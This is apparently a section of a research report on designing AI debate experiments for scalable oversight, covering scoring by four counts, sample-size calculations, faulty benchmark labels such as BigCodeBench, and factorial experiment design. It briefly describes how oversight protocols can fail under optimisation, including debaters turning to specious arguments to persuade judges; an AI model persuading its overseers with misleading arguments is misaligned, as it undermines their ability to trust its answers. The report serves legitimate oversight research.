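An accuracy figure doesn't distinguish accepting wrong answers from rejecting right ones. Elasky and colleagues argue that accepting a wrong answer is more harmful in training because it rewards flawed reasoning, whereas rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. The Qwen study gives some reason to track both errors, since its critic learned to condemn correct proposals. If a study publishes four counts (right answers accepted and rejected, wrong answers accepted and rejected), readers can calculate whichever score they prefer.

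The choice of score can reverse a ranking. After the argument on LessWrong over macro-F1, *When does debate help a weak judge?* also reported debate's gains over consultancy in other units, including balanced accuracy. This is the average of the share of right answers the judge accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects. Guessing scores 50 per cent, however often the guesser says "right".

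| Pair and task | Gain in accuracy (points) | Gain in balanced accuracy (points) | Gain in macro-F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger Qwen pair, code | 7.6 | 14.3 | 14.0 |
| Larger Qwen pair, mathematics | 2.5 | 6.3 | 15.5 |
| gpt-oss pair, mathematics | 5.0 | 5.8 | 6.4 |

By accuracy, the gpt-oss pair gained twice as much on mathematics as the Qwen pair. By macro-F1, it gained less than half as much.

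The four counts also make clear what an error rate is a percentage of. In Elasky and colleagues' study, debate lowered the acceptance of wrong answers by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, whereas the Qwen judge's acceptance of wrong answers fell by 35 points when it read a critic's opening statement as well as the bare answer. These are different comparisons, but the denominators probably differ too. The smaller figures are probably shares of all answers, and the larger one a share of wrong answers. About 26 per cent of the proposer's answers were wrong, so a fall of 35 points among wrong answers is about nine points among all answers.

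### Pressure to win, and a public record

A protocol that works with models that are only prompted may fail once the models are trained, as the version without a critic eventually did in Kenton and colleagues' 2026 study. A standard experiment would therefore run each protocol at several levels of optimisation. The levels can include a single draft, best-of-4 and best-of-16, all taken from one pool of drafts, and a team that can afford a training run would add one. The experiment would report whether judges accept more or fewer wrong answers as advisors get better at persuading them.

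Publishing every judgment and transcript lets researchers correct mistakes later. Elasky and colleagues used stored debates to try a stronger judge without running new debates, and Carro and colleagues used stored individual judgments to simulate panels of judges. Totals alone don't allow this kind of reanalysis, or a proper test of debate against consultancy that accounts for which topic each person saw.

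Elasky and colleagues' release is a reasonable template. It contains the prompts, the stored output of each round, a record of the model versions and dates, and checksums (short codes that reveal whether a file has changed) for the prompts and questions. Stored transcripts matter most for the Gemini and Claude models, because outsiders can use these only through the companies' services, and nobody can rerun the debates once a company withdraws a model.

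### How many judgments?

To tell apart two accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, a study needs roughly this many judgments in each condition:

n = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The constant gives a test at the usual 5 per cent level an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. For 60 and 70 per cent, the sum in brackets is 0.45 and the squared difference is 0.01, so n is about 350.

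| What the study must detect | Judgments per condition |
|---|---|
| 60 against 70 per cent, independent judgments | 350 |
| The same, with ten people judging each question (correlation 0.1) | 670 |
| The same, with one answer in ten wrongly labelled | 570 |
| The same, with one model judging the same questions in both conditions | 155 |
| 48.8 against 57.6 per cent, independent judgments | 490 |
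| A gain from debate that is ten points larger in one setting than in another | 720 in each of four groups |

A study needs more judgments when several people judge each question, because they tend to make the same mistakes on hard ones. With *m* people per question and a correlation of ρ between their verdicts, the number needed grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, which is 1.9 here. At a correlation of 0.1, the verdicts on one question never give more information than ten independent judgments, however many people judge it. The 47 questions in Khan and colleagues' main human comparison would therefore be equivalent to at most 470 independent judgments per condition.

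Carro and colleagues, who measured the 48.8 and 57.6, had 80 people in the consultancy group and 92 in the debate group. If the true difference were the one they measured, they would have had about a one-in-five chance of getting a statistically significant result with groups of that size. They could reliably detect only differences of about 21 points or more.

The researchers had calculated beforehand that 200 people, 20 in each of ten groups, would be enough. But that calculation was for a different test, of whether the protocols' effects depended on people's prior beliefs, and it assumed a medium effect. Between two groups, a medium effect is half a standard deviation, or about 25 percentage points when accuracy is near 50%. None of the studies with human judges has found a gap between debate and consultancy much larger than ten points.

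Model judges are cheaper to study partly because the same model can judge a question under both protocols without remembering its earlier verdict, whereas a person would remember. The 155 in the table is based on the assumption that the verdict changes on a fifth of the questions, from wrong to right on 15 per cent and from right to wrong on 5 per cent.

### Tasks with answers worth trusting

Wrong answer keys distort these calculations, and BigCodeBench, one of the field's candidate benchmarks, has many. When Elasky and colleagues had language models review all 1,140 of its problems, the review flagged 646, or 57 per cent. The most common fault was a specification with more than one reasonable reading (552 problems), followed by tests that crash or require something impossible (358). One problem asks for a series of values over a range of dates that includes both ends, so 1 to 10 January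 should give ten values, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, and the judge accepted them but was marked wrong under the answer key.

If a tenth of the labels were wrong at random, a ten-point gain would appear as an eight-point gain, and the study would need 570 judgments per condition instead of 350. The faults in BigCodeBench weren't random. In an earlier experiment on the uncorrected problems, judges' false-positive rate was 90 per cent after debate, against 30 per cent when they saw only the proposed answer. Elasky and colleagues trace the increase to the faulty problems. When the answer key marks a correct program as wrong, a judge who learns from a debate that the program meets its specification will score worse than one who learned nothing.

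The corrected version changes 768 problems, removes four and leaves the rest unchanged. The review caught nine of ten faults that users had already reported publicly. But models did most of the reviewing, working from transcripts of debates about the problems, so the remaining faults are likely to be the ones that debaters tend to miss. The corrected set therefore isn't a fully neutral test of debate.

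*When does debate help a weak judge?* lists the question sets that Elasky and Nakasako dropped. BigCodeBench, APPS (another programming set) and OMNI-Math had bad labels. On the logic puzzles of ZebraLogic and Knights and Knaves, the original ARC-AGI puzzles and the programming problems of HumanEval+, their models already solved nearly everything that was correctly labelled. When models make so few mistakes, a study needs many more questions to collect enough wrong answers. To detect a fall in the acceptance of wrong answers from 40 to 30 per cent, it needs about 350 wrong answers in each condition.

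| Proposer's accuracy (%) | Questions needed for 350 wrong answers |
|---|---|
| 62.5 (Gemini 3.1 Pro on ARC-AGI-2) | 930 |
| 73.7 (Qwen3.5-122B on CodeContests+) | 1,330 |
| 90 | 3,500 |
| 98 | 17,500 |

Judging the same answers under both protocols would cut these numbers by more than half. Even so, the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set has only 120 puzzles, and Gemini got about 45 of them wrong.

A label of "right" or "wrong" also doesn't show whether the judge had a good reason. A judge who rejects "eight" in the harbour-log question because the tally looks untidy gets the same credit as one who noticed that the *Marten* had sailed. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) argue that a protocol is less likely to keep working on harder problems if judges reach correct verdicts without finding the real error. Their five sets of questions, in medicine, mathematics, science, programming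 and Lojban, come with long solutions that experts have either confirmed or marked up to show what is wrong.

When a protocol does worse on harder questions, judges may find the debates more difficult to follow, or debaters on both sides may have turned to specious arguments because the truth no longer gives them an advantage. Accuracy falls in either case, so telling the two apart requires a record of the real errors, which shows whether the debaters were pointing at them.

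Elasky and colleagues found the same problem in pilot debates on mathematics. In one, the proposer assumed without proof that a sequence was the best possible, and the critic accepted the assumption. The final number was correct, so scoring against the answer key counts the debate as a success for everyone.

The errors in FindTheFlaws may differ from those a model makes when its task is to answer correctly or win a debate, because models wrote some of the flawed solutions on request, and experts then reviewed and sometimes rewrote them. Experts outperformed the best models of early 2025 on some combinations of task and subject, which is what a sandwiching study needs, but models have improved a great deal since then.

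### The standards that exist

SOlib, a Python package by Sudhir and colleagues, is the nearest thing to standard software. A researcher writes a new protocol as a short program and supplies a judge model, one or more advisor models and a set of questions with known answers. The package runs the protocol and calculates the agent score difference, so researchers can compare any two protocols, including those with no opponent, on the same questions.

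SOlib leaves the other choices, such as the tasks and the judge, to the user. None of the 2026 debate studies compared earlier in this report uses the agent score difference as its main score.

Borrowed prompts and code have done more to standardise procedure. But teams borrow only when they choose to build on each other's work, and they copy the parts that are convenient, which may not be the best ones.

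The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, has tried to coordinate which questions researchers study. Its Alignment Project publishes research priorities, and Geoffrey Irving, first author of the original debate proposal, set out those for cognitive science in 2025. Carro and colleagues cite the cognitive science priorities as one source of the idea that several judges might supervise a debate better than one. They also took up four questions about juries that Voudouris and colleagues had posed in 2026, such as whether jurors should differ from one another. An agenda like this can get several teams to study juries, but those teams could still make seven different choices and produce results nobody can combine.

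### Sampling designs instead of choosing one

*Beyond Playing 20 Questions with Nature* (Almaatouq et al., 2024) proposes an alternative for the social sciences called integrative experiment design. Researchers write down the choices that define a space of possible experiments, then run a sample from it instead of fixing one design. The results show where in the space an effect holds, and so where researchers should expect to find it in new studies.

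A small version of the experiment is feasible for debate. Of the seven choices, the standard set of conditions settles the baseline and the four counts settle the score. The other five each have two options in this version.

| Choice | One option | The other |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Medical questions | Mathematics problems |
| Judge | A person | A language model |
| Source of weakness | Debaters can read an expert's solution and the judge can't | Nobody sees a solution, and the judge is less skilled |
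| Sides | Assigned | Chosen by the advisor |
| Optimisation | One draft | Best-of-16 |

Crossing the source of weakness with the way sides are assigned would separate two choices that most earlier studies changed together. The five choices, with two options each, give 32 designs. A well-chosen half is enough, with each option appearing in eight of the 16 designs and each pair of options from different choices in four. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains that factorial designs like this one let researchers study several factors, and how they interact, in one experiment.

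Suppose that each of the 16 designs has 90 judgments of debates and 90 of a single advisor, or 2,880 in all. To test whether debate gains more when a text is hidden, the researcher compares the eight designs that hide it with the eight that don't. This gives 720 judgments in each of the four groups, as the sample-size table requires. The researcher can use the same 2,880 judgments to test each of the other four choices in the same way. Five separate experiments would need 14,400 judgments.

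People would make half the judgments. This would cost roughly £8,300 before fees and staff time, assuming that each judgment takes 15 minutes, that people are paid £17 an hour (about what Carro and colleagues paid the people who read debates), and that a quarter of recruits give unusable answers, as in that study. The models would make about 214,000 calls, mostly for the best-of-16 drafts. These would cost about $2,000 at the rate Arcadia Alignment paid, around a cent a call. Running all six standard conditions would bring the payments to people to about £25,000.

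In this sketch, ninety judgments per condition are too few to learn much about any single design on its own. Because the experiment runs only half the designs, the analysis can't separate the joint effect of any two choices from the joint effect of the other three. It also tests only two options per choice, so it would miss a benefit that peaks between them; debate, for example, may help judges of middling skill most.

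A second round could add intermediate judges wherever the first round's results were hardest to predict. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* notes that anyone who adapts an experiment like this must record every change and use statistical methods that account for the changes. A sample also covers only the choices that someone thought to list. For example, the table omits limits on critique length, which decided the outcome of Kenton and colleagues' 2026 training runs.

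### Beyond any specification

Even a perfectly specified experiment would need questions with known answers. Researchers could reduce this problem by using questions that will be answered later, such as forecasts or open problems that somebody goes on to solve. Nobody could leak those answers to the judge, but such questions do eventually get answered, while a flaw hidden in a million lines of code may never be found. Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that mechanisms that do well in their tests might work only where the truth can be checked.

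A specification also can't supply models that don't exist yet. An experimenter can widen the gap between judge and debaters by picking a weaker judge, but only up to a point. If the judge is as weak as the small open models that mostly sided with the first speaker, it can't follow the debate, and the results don't show what would happen with superhuman debaters. The alternative is to measure a trend across today's models and extend it, as Sudhir and colleagues do, though they say that such a trend doesn't formally guarantee anything about superhuman systems.
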